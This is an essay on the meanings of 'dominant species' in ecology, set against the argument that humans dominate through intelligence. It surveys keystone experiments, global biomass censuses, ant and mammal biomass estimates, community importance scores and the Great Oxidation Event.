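# What counts as species dominance, and whether human dominance is mainly cognitive

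## The claim and what ecologists mean by a dominant species

Humans dominate the Earth and chimpanzees do not, although the two species are close relatives. A common explanation is that the ancestors of humans became somewhat cleverer than the ancestors of chimpanzees, and that this gave them power over the rest of the living world. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans would quickly gain vast power over them.

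The strength of the inference depends on what "dominate" means. Grass dominates a prairie without controlling what happens to the bison, whereas forecasts about AI concern whether machines could control the fate of people who resist them. If human dominance means large numbers, or the amount of land and air humans have altered, it is weak evidence for such forecasts, and anyone who uses it needs a further argument connecting abundance or disturbance to control. Human dominance also has to be defined before anyone can say what produced it, because intelligence may explain one kind of dominance well and another hardly at all.

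### Some facts and units

The human and chimpanzee lines separated around six or seven million years ago, though estimates from fossils and genes range from about five to ten million. Their last common ancestor was an ape different from both, and both lines have kept evolving since. An adult human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres, a little over three times the size of an adult chimpanzee's, at about 400, though the two species have broadly similar body weights. Whether a threefold difference counts as "modest" is debatable, but it is small compared with the gap between either brain and a mouse's, which is about half a cubic centimetre. Volume is also only a rough guide to what a brain can do.

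A species is roughly a set of populations whose members can interbreed. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and it may contain one species or a million. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, whereas ants are a clade of many thousand species, and bacteria are a far larger and older group. Popular comparisons of humans with "the ants" therefore compare one species with thousands. A like-for-like comparison would be between humans and one species of ant, or between all mammals and all ants.

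Biomass is the total mass of living matter in a group. Biologists who compare very different organisms usually count only the carbon, because water content varies so much between bodies (a jellyfish is nearly all water). They measure it in gigatons of carbon (Gt C), and a gigaton is a billion metric tons. Humans contain about 0.06 Gt C. Their wet weight, which is what a bathroom scale measures, is about 0.43 Gt, or eight billion bodies averaging some 54 kilograms with children included. For animals, wet weight is thus about seven times carbon mass. The factor is lower for wood because it is drier. Comparing one group's carbon mass with another's wet weight therefore gives a result that is off by several times.

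### Dominant species in a local community

Ecologists mean something much narrower by "dominant species" than the popular claim implies. They apply the term within a community, which is the set of populations that live together in one place. Communities typically consist of a few abundant species, called the dominants, and many rare ones. On exposed rocks along the Pacific coast of Washington State, the obvious candidate is the California mussel, *Mytilus californianus*, which forms dense beds that can take over most of the available rock. Dominants also matter because they typically provide most of the energy flow in their communities, as Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996) explain in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, and because they provide the three-dimensional structure in which other organisms shelter.

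In *Benefits of plant diversity to ecosystems*, the British plant ecologist J. P. Grime (1998) made the link between abundance and importance explicit in his "mass ratio" hypothesis, which holds that a plant species' share of the total plant biomass predicts how much it affects ecosystem processes such as productivity and nutrient cycling. Grime reasons that plants affect an ecosystem by building tissue from light, air, water and minerals and shedding it as litter, so a species can have a large effect on these processes only if it accounts for a large share of them. He cites an experiment on five herbaceous communities in which researchers measured plant traits in the laboratory, averaged them in proportion to each species' abundance in the field, and used the averages to accurately predict how well the communities would withstand drought, late frost and fire.

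Grime restricted the hypothesis to autotrophs, organisms that make their own food. For herbivores, predators, parasites and symbionts he expected effects "less predictably related to abundance". Humans, chimpanzees and ants are not autotrophs, so the best-known argument from mass to importance does not cover them. The vegetation samples behind his scheme were also small, at about one square metre. He set the boundary between dominants and the "subordinate" plants below them at 10 per cent of relative abundance, a figure he called arbitrary. Subordinates usually outnumber dominants but make up less of the biomass, so even in one square metre of pasture, counting plants and weighing them can identify different species as dominant.

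Grime also suggested that subordinates might influence which dominants return after a fire or drought has thinned them out, because a low cover of subordinates may let some seedlings through and hold others back. He described the evidence for this as anecdotal.

By 2019 ecologists were using "dominant" in enough different ways that one group reviewed the historical definitions and proposed a combined one. They defined a dominant species as one that is abundant relative to its neighbours where it occurs, is widespread across the landscape, and has an impact on the community or ecosystem. Including impact changes the concept quite a lot, because field surveys can measure abundance, but establishing impact requires removing the species, or finding a place that lacks it, and seeing what happens. When the group pooled published removal experiments, they found that losing a species that researchers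 had labelled dominant can significantly change both how an ecosystem functions and what lives in it.

Field studies still set their own thresholds. *Understanding different dominance patterns in western Amazonian forests* defines the dominants as the top-ranked tree species that together make up half of the relative abundance summed over all plots. *Analysis of the Structure and Functioning of the Chudao Oyster Reef Ecosystem* multiplies a species' share of all individuals by the fraction of sampling stations where it was found, and counts the species as dominant if the product exceeds 0.02. Under this rule, a species that makes up 3 per cent of the individuals and occurs at every station scores 0.03 and is dominant, though the same share would make it a subordinate in one of Grime's meadows.

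Ant researchers consider behaviour as well as numbers. In *Dominance in a ground‐dwelling ant community of banana agroecosystem*, a species ranked as dominant only if it appeared at more than 10 per cent of all baits, controlled more than a quarter of the baits where it appeared, and reached a set level of average abundance. This is the only ecological usage here that includes control in the definition, and it refers to control of a single resource, against other ants, in one plantation.

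### Keystones and engineers on the same shore

The Washington mussel beds are in ecology textbooks because of an experiment by the American zoologist Robert Paine. From June 1963 he kept a strip of shore at Mukkaw Bay, about eight metres long and two metres high, free of the predatory sea star *Pisaster ochraceus*, and left an adjacent strip alone for comparison. Paine (1966) reported in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* that by September a small acorn barnacle held 60 to 80 per cent of the space. By the following June, young mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out the acorn barnacles. Most of the seaweeds were dying off for lack of bare rock, the chitons and larger limpets moved away, and the number of species fell from 15 to eight. The comparison strip changed little. The losses included a sponge that *Pisaster* does not eat. The sea star had kept space open for the sponge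 by eating the animals that would otherwise have taken the rock.

On this shore, the mussel (*Mytilus*) would win the competition for space if the sea star (*Pisaster*) did not interfere. Paine described both as dominant. He expected the cleared strip to end up "dominated by *Mytilus*", and he captioned his diagram of who eats whom at the bay as the "*Pisaster* dominated subweb". In 1969 he gave the sea star's role its own name, keystone species, after the wedge-shaped stone that holds an arch together.

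Power and nine co-authors, including Paine, later defined the term more strictly. A keystone species must have an effect on its community that is both large and disproportionate to its abundance. They measure the disproportion by dividing the change that follows a species' removal by its share of the biomass. A cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze might have an enormous effect for its biomass but still too slight an effect overall to qualify, whereas a distemper virus that killed lions might qualify. They also sketched where familiar organisms would fall by effect and biomass. Trees, giant kelp, prairie grass and reef-building corals are dominants because their large effects are in line with their large biomass, while *Pisaster* and the sea otter have large effects despite their small biomass. Power and colleagues described the positions on the sketch as educated guesses.

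Besides taking up room, a mussel bed physically changes its surroundings. In *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers*, Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1994) coined the term "ecosystem engineers" for organisms that alter the supply of resources to other species through such changes. Some, such as trees and corals, do this with their own bodies. Others rework outside material, as beavers do when they turn living trees into a dam that creates a pond. The paper's examples include a different mussel, from the salt marshes of Rhode Island, whose dense beds and anchoring threads bind the sediment and protect it from storms. The definition excludes food and living space that an organism supplies directly, so a barnacle attached to a mussel's shell does not benefit from engineering, but a worm in the silt beneath the bed does. Jones and colleagues concede that this exclusion is a matter of choice.

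These effects are large enough to overturn the lesson most people draw from Paine's experiment. Paine counted the larger organisms living on the rock and noted that he had no data on the smaller animals among the mussels' threads. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment, the Most-Cited Empirical Article*, included these animals, using later surveys from Tatoosh Island, also in Washington. With sea stars present, the rock itself carries some 15 to 18 species, and the total is around 45 when species that live attached to others are added. Without sea stars, the rock carries about eight species, but more than 300 live in the thick mussel bed that replaces the others. Removing the predator therefore lowers diversity or raises it several times over, depending on which species one counts, so anyone measuring a species' effect has to choose which quantity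 to measure.

Keystone status also varies from place to place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'* (2024), the ecologist Bruce Menge, a former student of Paine's, found that *Pisaster* has its strongest influence in pools under heavy wave action and is hardly a keystone in sheltered places. In Alaska, where the California mussel is absent, Paine reportedly called it "just another sea star". Dominance depends on the setting too, since a mussel that dominates a Washington headland is unimportant a hundred metres inland.

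### From a stretch of shore to the planet

Ecologists developed the term "dominant species" for small areas, such as a square metre of meadow or a strip of rock. The term loses some of its meaning when "the dominant species on Earth" extends it to all living things.

Relative abundance is decent evidence of competitive success among species that need the same resources, such as mussels, barnacles and seaweeds on bare rock, or meadow plants sharing light and soil. Humans, oaks and soil bacteria do not compete in that way. They can still be ranked by the mass of carbon they contain, but if an oak forest outweighs a city, that is not because oaks have outcompeted people. The ranking then depends mostly on which species are compared. Humans make up well under one per cent of the world's living matter, which would put them far below Grime's cut-off, but they would rank very high among large wild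 land mammals.

Human dominance is also harder to test. Paine could compare two strips of shore, but we have no second Earth without people to compare with ours. Islands that people reached late are a partial substitute, though they differ from one another in many other ways.

Humans make up a tiny share of the biomass but have a very large effect, which, taken strictly, is the opposite of what Power and colleagues mean by a dominant species and close to what they mean by a keystone. Several ecologists have classed humans as keystones or something similar. Jones and colleagues call humans ecosystem engineers "par excellence". In 2016 Paine and the marine ecologist Boris Worm proposed that humans are a "hyperkeystone" species, one that affects ecosystems largely by exploiting other keystones. The terms for effects work better at a planetary scale than the term for abundance does, because it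 makes sense to ask how much would change without a species at any scale, even where nobody can run the experiment. But the terms for effects have become looser with use. Quanta Magazine reports that one researcher searched 157 studies and found 230 species that someone had called a keystone, and Menge complains that there is no agreed standard for applying the term.

None of these terms captures what people seem to mean when they say that humans dominate chimpanzees. The sea star at Mukkaw Bay keeps seaweeds on the rock as a side effect of eating mussels. If a new competitor smothered the seaweeds, the sea star would not change its methods to save them. People who set out to preserve or eliminate a species can try one method after another until something works. The ants at their baits are the closest ecological case, but they compete over one thing with rivals much like themselves.

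Researchers who study animal behaviour use the word in another sense. They call an individual dominant when others in its group give way to it over food, mates or a place to sit. A chimpanzee's high rank in its group does not protect it from leopards or loggers, for example. Because this sense describes a relation between members of one species, we can set it aside here.

That leaves three senses in which one might say that a species, or a whole clade, dominates:

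- Dominance by mass is having a large share of living matter or of individuals, or lasting a long time as a lineage.
- Dominance by effect is changing ecosystems or the planet a great deal, whether or not anything aims at the change.
- Dominance by control is being able to make other species' fates follow one's own aims, over a wide range of aims and against resistance.

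## Dominance measured by mass, numbers and persistence

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of all the kingdoms of life. They put the total at about 550 gigatons of carbon, of which humans make up 0.06 gigatons, or about one part in nine thousand. By mass, humans are nowhere near dominant on the planet as a whole, though they lead or nearly lead in some narrower comparisons.

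### How biologists weigh the living world

Researchers can't weigh all the world's bacteria, so the census extrapolates from samples. They count organisms at many sites and look for a correlation between density and a variable known worldwide, such as temperature, depth or vegetation type. They use it to estimate numbers in unsampled places, then multiply the total count by an average mass per individual to get the biomass.

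Bar-On and colleagues estimated the biomass of microbes in seawater from three data sets, which gave totals of 1.7, 1.3 and 0.8 × 10²⁹ cells. The geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1.2 × 10²⁹ cells. A single very high estimate distorts this mean less than it would distort an ordinary average. A typical cell contains about 11 femtograms (11 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams) of carbon, so the cells together contain about 1.3 Gt C. Allowing for the larger cells attached to drifting particles raises the estimate to 1.6 Gt C.

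Errors multiply in a calculation like this, so the census gives each uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 10 on an estimate of 70 means the true value probably lies between 7 and 700, with roughly 95 per cent confidence. The ranges in the table are calculated from these factors. Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life, and biologists call both groups prokaryotes. Protists are mostly single-celled too, but their cells have a nucleus. Arthropods include insects, spiders and crustaceans.

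| Group | Best estimate (Gt C) | Uncertainty factor | Range (Gt C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 | 4–36 |
| Archaea | 7 | 13 | 0.5–90 |
| Protists | 4 | 4 | 1–16 |
| Animals | 2 | 5 | 0.4–10 |
| – marine arthropods | 1 | | |
| – fish | 0.7 | | |
| – land arthropods | 0.2 | | |
| – livestock | 0.1 | | |
| – humans | 0.06 | | |
| – wild mammals | 0.007 | | |
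| – wild birds | 0.002 | | |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01–4 |
| All life | 550 | 1.7 | 320–940 |

The figure for plants is fairly solid because it averages seven global maps, some built from national forest inventories and others from satellite data, and the maps agree well. The figure for bacteria is weak because about 60 of the 70 Gt C lies deep under the continents, where there are few boreholes to sample. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the ratio of cells attached to rock to cells floating in the water in deep aquifers.

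Later work has lowered the bacterial figure. In *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface*, Magnabosco and colleagues (2018) made a new count of cells under the continents and estimated that all prokaryotes together contain about 23 to 31 Gt C. They describe this as 4 to 10 times less than previous estimates, though it is about a third of the census's 77 Gt C for bacteria and archaea. *Life in deep Earth totals 15 to 23 billion tons of carbon* (2018), a news report, puts the deep part of the total at 15 to 23 Gt C. That leaves about 8 Gt C in soils and seawater, close to Bar-On and colleagues' estimate, so nearly all of the revision concerns life deep underground.

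A more recent figure for prokaryotic biomass, about 200 Gt, looks like an increase but may not be one if it is wet weight rather than carbon. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure, citing *Towards a quantitative view of the global ubiquity of biofilms* (2019), by two of the census's authors. The 2025 paper's figure for humanity, 0.43 Gt, is wet weight. If the 200 Gt is too, and microbes contain about as much water as people, dividing by seven gives a little under 30 Gt C, which is inside the range that Magnabosco and colleagues gave.

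The revision widens plants' lead in mass. In the original census, plants outweighed bacteria in about 90 per cent of random draws from the two estimated ranges, typically by six to one. With the revised estimate of 23 to 31 Gt C for all prokaryotes, plants outweigh them by between 15 and 20 to one. Prokaryotes still outweigh humans by a factor of about 400.

### All the ants and all the people

Until recently, nobody had enough field data to check the common claim that the world's ants weigh as much as its humans. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) estimated the number and mass of ants worldwide using 489 studies from every continent with ants.

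Schultheiss and colleagues estimated the number of ants on Earth mainly from samples of leaf litter. Field workers collect the fallen leaves from a measured patch of ground and extract every ant, which gives a density per square metre. The team averaged these densities for each biome (a broad habitat type such as tropical moist forest), multiplied by the area of the biome, and got a total of about 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground. They added a rough figure for the canopy, based on 24 studies in which researchers had fogged treetops with insecticide and counted the ants that fell. Because most of a colony stays in the nest, they assumed that foragers make up 22 per cent of an average colony and divided the sum by 0.22. This gave almost 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) ants, or about 2.5 million for each person alive.

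To convert this to mass, they averaged the dry weights of workers from 534 species, which range from 0.004 to 57 milligrams. The mean is 1.24 milligrams, half of it carbon, so the world's ants contain about 12.3 million tons of carbon (Mt C), a fifth of the roughly 60 Mt C in humans. The ant total also exceeds the census figure of 9 Mt C for wild birds and mammals combined, but only narrowly at the low end of its standard error, 9.2 Mt C. More than three-quarters of the ants in the total stay in the nest and were not sampled, so the total depends as much on the estimate that 22 per cent of ants leave the nest as on all the leaf-litter samples.

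The older estimates rested on much weaker evidence. Most derive from a guess that the world contains 10¹⁸ insects, which its author extrapolated from densities in south-eastern England and called a "questionable occupation". The entomologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson assumed that one insect in a hundred is an ant. Schultheiss and colleagues calculate that the pair's numbers imply between 2.5 and 25 Mt C, well short of human biomass, although people often credit them with claiming that ants match humans in biomass. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, read the pair's 2009 book as implying up to 100 Mt C. They also trace the earliest published count of the world's ants to a 1983 children's book of animal facts, which was written in consultation with unnamed scientists and showed no working. The one recent scientific estimate near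 human biomass, about 70 Mt C, relied on the share of ants among arthropods in two studies of Southeast Asian rainforests that are unusually rich in ants.

Estimates of ants' total mass could still rise to match that of humans. Fayle and Klimes consider the new figure almost certainly too low, because it leaves out underground species, larvae and queens, and because insecticide fog released from the ground may not reach the upper canopy. In one Bornean forest, fogging all the layers of the canopy yielded 806 ants per square metre, compared with an average of 40 when researchers fogged from the ground. A worldwide survey of soil and litter animals found about 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forests, compared with 28 to 58 in the estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues. However, ant specialists probably prefer to sample undisturbed habitats, which would bias the figure upward.

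Ants would need to be about five times as abundant as the 2022 estimate to match human biomass. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) used data from around 500 sites and found that ants make up about a tenth of the 200 million tons (dry weight) of arthropods in the soil. Those ants contain about 10 Mt C, not counting any in trees. This is close to the 2022 estimate, which was made in a different way, so for now the claim that ants weigh as much as people lacks support. Termites are a better candidate, since they account for about 40 per cent of the same soil biomass and the census estimate for them is about 50 Mt C.

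### Mammals since 1850

Humans are more dominant by mass when compared only with other mammals. In the census figures, they make up about a third of mammal biomass, livestock make up most of the rest, and wild mammals make up about 4 per cent.

Biologists disagree about how to count wild mammals, even though mammals are easier to count than ants. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated that wild land mammals have a total wet weight of about 20 million tons (Mt). They based this on population totals for several hundred species, taken largely from the assessments behind the Red List of threatened species. The ecologist Luca Santini and two co-authors objected that these population totals come from inconsistent sources and that the paper understated its uncertainty. They proposed multiplying each species' local population density by the area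 of its range, which gives 55 Mt for just 158 species.

Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, repeated that calculation and found that ten large, closely monitored species account for about 85 per cent of the 55 Mt. The calculation gives ten times as many blue wildebeest as specialists accept, and twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every Australian. Field biologists tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities overstate the average across a species' range. The reply is convincing on the wildebeest and the kangaroo, but it does less to settle how well anyone knows the populations of the thousands of small species that nobody monitors. The human population weighs about 430 Mt, eight times even the disputed figure, so the comparison with humans holds either way.

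*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 Mt, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 Mt, while the biomass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. Marine mammal biomass fell by about 70 per cent, despite a moderate increase in recent decades, but only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species went extinct, so a count of species would have missed most of the loss. The nineteenth-century figures rely on limited data.

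Nautilus (2025) reports the same result as a fall in the wild share of mammal biomass from around half to roughly 5 per cent. Most of this drop reflects growth in the mass of humans and their domesticated mammals. Even if wild mammals had stayed at 200 Mt, their share would have fallen to about 15 per cent. Bar-On and colleagues also compared present biomass with levels before the great prehistoric extinctions, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* disputes their baseline.

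### The ranking depends on the grouping

Antarctic krill, a single species of swimming crustacean about six centimetres long, has a biomass of about 0.05 Gt C. Humans have 0.06 Gt C, and cattle have a similar amount. The uncertainties are too large to say which of the three is heaviest. A large biomass therefore does not require a complex brain, whatever the reason humans reached theirs.

The average ant species has far less mass than humans but many more individuals. Taxonomists have named more than 15,700 ant species and subspecies, and perhaps as many again are still undescribed. Dividing the 12.3 Mt C of all ants among the named ones gives an average of about 780 tons of carbon each, which humans outweigh by a factor of more than 70,000. The same division gives over a trillion individuals each, compared with eight billion people. Ant species vary enormously around these averages, but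 few if any can approach humans in mass.

The choice of grouping matters at other levels too. Bar-On and colleagues found that humans and livestock together outweigh all other vertebrates except fish. If fish are included, at 0.7 Gt C, humans and livestock no longer outweigh the rest. Humans make up about 3 per cent of total animal biomass, and marine arthropods outweigh them more than fifteen times.

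Humans are one species, so a natural comparison is with other single species. By mass, humans rank at or near the top only among animals. The northern conifer forests contain tens of gigatons of carbon, mostly in a few dozen tree species, so several of those species must outweigh humanity many times over. The comparison hardly makes sense for bacteria, because they exchange genes across lineages and biologists have no agreed way to divide them into species.

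Humans clearly lead only when they are grouped with livestock and compared with other mammals. This grouping is not based on descent. Cattle are more closely related to whales than to people, and Bar-On and colleagues note that livestock is not a valid taxonomic division. Livestock are counted with humans because humans own them. By that criterion crops belong in the total too, and their 10 Gt C would raise it about sixtyfold, to around 2 per cent of all life. The combined figure is meaningful, but it mixes dominance by mass with dominance by control, and whether cattle gain anything from their numbers is a question about control.

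### Wood, deep microbes and headcounts

Some of the carbon in the census is in dead or barely active material. About 70 per cent of plant biomass is stems and trunks, which consist mostly of dead cell walls. About 90 per cent of bacterial biomass lies deep underground, where cells take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. When Bar-On and colleagues excluded both, plants still came first, with about 150 Gt C of roots and leaves, but bacteria fell to about 9 Gt C, roughly level with fungi at 12 Gt C. The human share rose to about three parts in ten thousand of the total.

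This ranking is not obviously fairer. Wood supports a tree much as bone supports a horse, yet estimates of mammal biomass include skeletons. Bar-On and colleagues similarly compare plant cell walls to animal skeletons and to the material that binds microbial films together. They subtracted stems but not roots, which also contain a good deal of cell wall, because the proportion in roots is harder to estimate globally.

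Biomass is also a stock, as Encyclopedia of the Environment explains, so it measures how much carbon organisms hold at one moment, not how much they produce in a year. Land holds about 470 Gt C of living matter and the sea about 6 Gt C, yet photosynthesis produces roughly as much in the sea as on land. This is possible because tiny drifting algae in the sea grow and get eaten within days. The sea's producers amount to about 1 Gt C at any moment and support some 5 Gt C of consumers, which would be impossible if the producers grew as slowly as trees. An organism can therefore supply a large share of the world's food while making up very little of its biomass.

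Counting individuals favours small animals. The soil contains about 10¹⁹ arthropods, according to Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, or more than a billion per person, and about 95 per cent of them are mites and springtails. Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, outnumber every other kind of animal but make up about 1 per cent of animal biomass. Our World in Data notes that rodents and bats are over 90 per cent of individual wild mammals, whereas deer and boar make up almost half the biomass of wild land mammals. A headcount counts a mite the same as an elephant, and few people would call the mite dominant on that ground. Headcounts are useful, though, for estimating how many individuals a catastrophe would have to kill to wipe out a group.

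### Bacteria and the argument from persistence

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for bacteria in *Full House* (1996), arguing that by any reasonable criterion they are, and always have been, the dominant form of life. They appear among the oldest fossils, from about three and a half billion years ago, they live almost everywhere, and they would survive disasters that would wipe out large animals. They have also remained the most common form of life even as larger and more complex organisms appeared.

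Gould argued that evolution only appears to climb towards complexity. Life began about as simple as living things can be, he reasoned, so lineages had much more room to become complex than to become simpler. He compared this with a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunkard cannot pass through the wall, so he eventually falls in the gutter without having aimed for it. Likewise, lineages that drift at random in complexity will eventually produce a few very complex organisms, and the most complex of these will become more complex over time, even though the typical organism remains a bacterium.

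If Gould is right, the existence of one very intelligent species is poor evidence that evolution generally favours intelligence. His argument also makes it hard to credit intelligence with success in mass, numbers or persistence, since the organisms that succeed most in these ways have no brains. It does not count against the claim that humans have more control over other species than any other animal has, because that claim concerns one unusual species at the far end of the range, and Gould accepted that the range had extended. His phrase "any reasonable criterion" is too broad, because none of his criteria measures whether bacteria have aims or can achieve them.

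Gould's evidence on mass is out of date. He relied on a speculation by the astrophysicist Thomas Gold that microbes in the pores of deep rock might weigh 200,000 Gt, enough to cover the land a metre and a half deep. The recent figure for all prokaryotes is about 200 Gt, a thousand times smaller, and plants easily outweigh them today. But bacteria may have led by mass for most of the past. According to *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface*, life underground may have outweighed life at the surface by about ten to one before land plants evolved half a billion years ago. Gould's claim about how common bacteria are does not depend on mass and still holds, since seawater alone contains more than 10¹⁹ microbial cells for each human being.

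The grouping problem also affects persistence. Every organism alive today descends from the same ancient cells, so the line leading to humans is exactly as old as the line leading to any bacterium. Living as a small single cell without a nucleus has lasted for three and a half billion years, but so has the human way of life if it is described loosely enough, as being made of cells. Comparing named groups gives definite answers, though they depend on how taxonomists define the groups. Ants have existed for over a hundred million years, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. Chimpanzees separated from bonobos, their closest relatives, roughly one to two million years ago, so they have lasted several times as long as humans as a separate species.

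## Dominance measured by effects on the planet

A species is dominant by its effects if the world would be very different without it. When a species has spread over the whole planet, researchers have to estimate what the world would be like without it, usually from fossils or from models of what would grow if people had left the land alone.

Humans are far more dominant when measured by their effects on the planet than when measured by their mass. Cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, were also extremely dominant by this measure more than two billion years ago, when they added oxygen to the air. They have no nervous system, so a very large effect on the planet is not in itself evidence of intelligence.

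### The community importance formula

Power and colleagues give the name community importance (CI) to their measure of a species' effect relative to its abundance. For a species that researchers can remove completely, it is:

CI = [(tN − tD)/tN] × (1/p)

- t is some measurable trait of the community, such as the number of species or the yearly growth of plants.
- tN is the value of the trait in the intact community.
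- tD is its value after the species has gone.
- p is the species' share of the biomass before its removal.

Suppose a seaweed makes up 20 per cent of the biomass on a reef, and the number of species falls from 50 to 40 when divers clear it away. The bracket is (50 − 40)/50, or 0.2, and dividing by 0.2 gives a CI of 1, which means the seaweed's effect is exactly in proportion to its abundance. CI is negative if the trait increases after the removal, and a keystone species has a CI far above 1 or far below −1.

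For humans, the trait can be the biomass of wild land mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate this at about 0.003 Gt C today and, following an earlier estimate, at 0.02 Gt C before the large prehistoric extinctions. The bracketed term is then (0.003 − 0.02)/0.003, or about −5.7. The last step is to divide this by the human share of the community, but it isn't obvious what counts as the community.

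| Community | Total biomass (Gt C) | Human share (p) | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.17 | 0.35 | −16 |
| Animals | 2 | 0.03 | −190 |
| All life | 550 | 0.00011 | −52,000 |

The score changes more than three-thousandfold from the first row to the last, although the effect on wild mammals is the same in each. Even the −16 depends on how p is defined. Power and colleagues divide a species' biomass by that of all *other* species, which would raise the human share of mammals to 0.56 and bring the score to about −10. The formula works on a shore, where the community is whatever lives on the rock, but for a species that lives nearly everywhere, the score depends largely on which community is chosen.

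The sign of human community importance (CI) can change with the trait measured. The total mass of mammals has risen about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.17 Gt C, because the mass of people and livestock has increased by much more than the mass of wild mammals has declined. If total mass is the trait and mammals are the community, human CI is about +2.

The formula also treats gains and losses unequally. If a species increases a trait, the bracket can never exceed 1. If it reduces a trait, the bracket has no lower limit, because the formula divides by the small amount that remains. Loiselle, Proulx and Pellerin (2025), in *Adapting the concept of functionally dominant species for observational data*, consider this a flaw and divide by the sum of the two values instead, which keeps the bracket between −1 and 1. This changes the three human scores to roughly −2, −25 and −6,800, which are less extreme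 but still differ by a factor of more than three thousand.

CI therefore measures effect per unit of mass. Dominance by effect is closer to the total effect, which is the bracket alone. A rare species could have a very high CI and still change very little, as with the sneezing wildebeest. Worm and Paine's *Humans as a Hyperkeystone Species* (2016) examines human effects that run through other keystone species. These effects do not depend on the total mass of people. When hunters killed sea otters for fur, for example, the sea urchins that otters eat survived and grazed down the kelp.

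### How far to trust the human score

The weakest number in the calculation is the baseline of 0.02 Gt C. Bar-On and colleagues say that values from before human influence are very difficult to estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* disputes their baseline. Rosenberg and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the census, put the loss of wild mammal biomass at about tenfold rather than sevenfold, which would change the score among mammals from −16 to about −25.

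It is also uncertain how much of the loss people caused. Bar-On and colleagues write only that human activity "contributed to" the extinctions, and the climate was also changing during part of the period. If humans caused half the loss, the score among mammals would be about −8, which would still be a large effect.

A before-and-after comparison also differs from a removal experiment. If every human disappeared tomorrow, deer and wild boar might multiply, but mammoths would not return. The 0.02 Gt C therefore roughly indicates what the world would be like if humans had never spread, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if they disappeared now. Even in real experiments, the full effect can take a long time to appear. Power and colleagues describe an experiment on seed-eating desert rodents in which strong effects took more than ten years to emerge. They write that the loss of top predators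 in tropical forests takes decades to centuries to have its full impact.

### How cyanobacteria changed the air

The Great Oxidation Event was the first lasting rise of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. It began with a change in how some bacteria photosynthesised. Photosynthesis needs electrons, which older photosynthetic bacteria took from hydrogen gas or dissolved iron, both in limited supply. The ancestors of cyanobacteria evolved a way to take them from water, which was practically unlimited, and discarded the oxygen that this released. *Bioavailable phosphite in the surface ocean during the Great Oxidation Event* suggests that the total growth of photosynthetic life may have increased tenfold as the new method spread.

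Photosynthesis that releases oxygen may be as old as 3.5 billion years and certainly existed by 2.5 billion years ago, according to Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*. Yet the air remained almost free of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, and possibly for a billion. Oxygen reacted with methane from other microbes and with gases and iron from the Earth's interior. With no ozone layer, ultraviolet light reached the lower atmosphere and split water vapour into fragments that sped up the reaction between methane and oxygen.

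Over time, Earth's interior supplied less material that could react with oxygen. In the computer model that Horne and colleagues used, enough oxygen survives for an ozone layer to begin to form when photosynthetic production, divided by the square root of the net supply of oxygen-consuming chemicals, passes a critical value. The ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so an oxygen molecule lasts about a thousand times longer in the air and oxygen builds up rapidly. The rise slows when there is enough oxygen to react with rocks on land, which consumes some of it.

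The model's makers were also surprised to find that the earlier oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved in the model, the longer the atmosphere took to change. Early growth was limited by a shortage of phosphorus, a nutrient that comes mostly from the weathering of continents. Nearly the same organisms could therefore release oxygen for a very long time with little effect on the air, then transform it once the planet's chemistry had shifted. A species' effect depends on its setting at this scale too, as it does for sea stars on exposed and sheltered shores.

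Geologists date the event mainly from sulphur in old rocks. In air with almost no oxygen, sunlight gives sulphur compounds an unusual mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses), and rocks stop preserving this mix once oxygen exceeds about a millionth of its present level. Grains of pyrite and uraninite that rivers carried before the event are further evidence of low oxygen, because these minerals break down in oxygen-rich air. According to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, the grains indicate that oxygen was below about one six-thousandth of its present level.

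Estimates of how long the Great Oxidation Event lasted have grown. According to *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*, geologists first thought that the sulphur signal vanished once, over one to ten million years. In *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode*, Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026) date the whole episode from about 2.43 to 2.06 billion years ago, some 370 million years in which oxygen rose and fell repeatedly. They studied phosphorus in a drill core from South Africa and concluded that melting ice sheets washed the nutrient into the sea, where it fed blooms of oxygen-producing microbes. Iron minerals later trapped the phosphorus, and oxygen fell.

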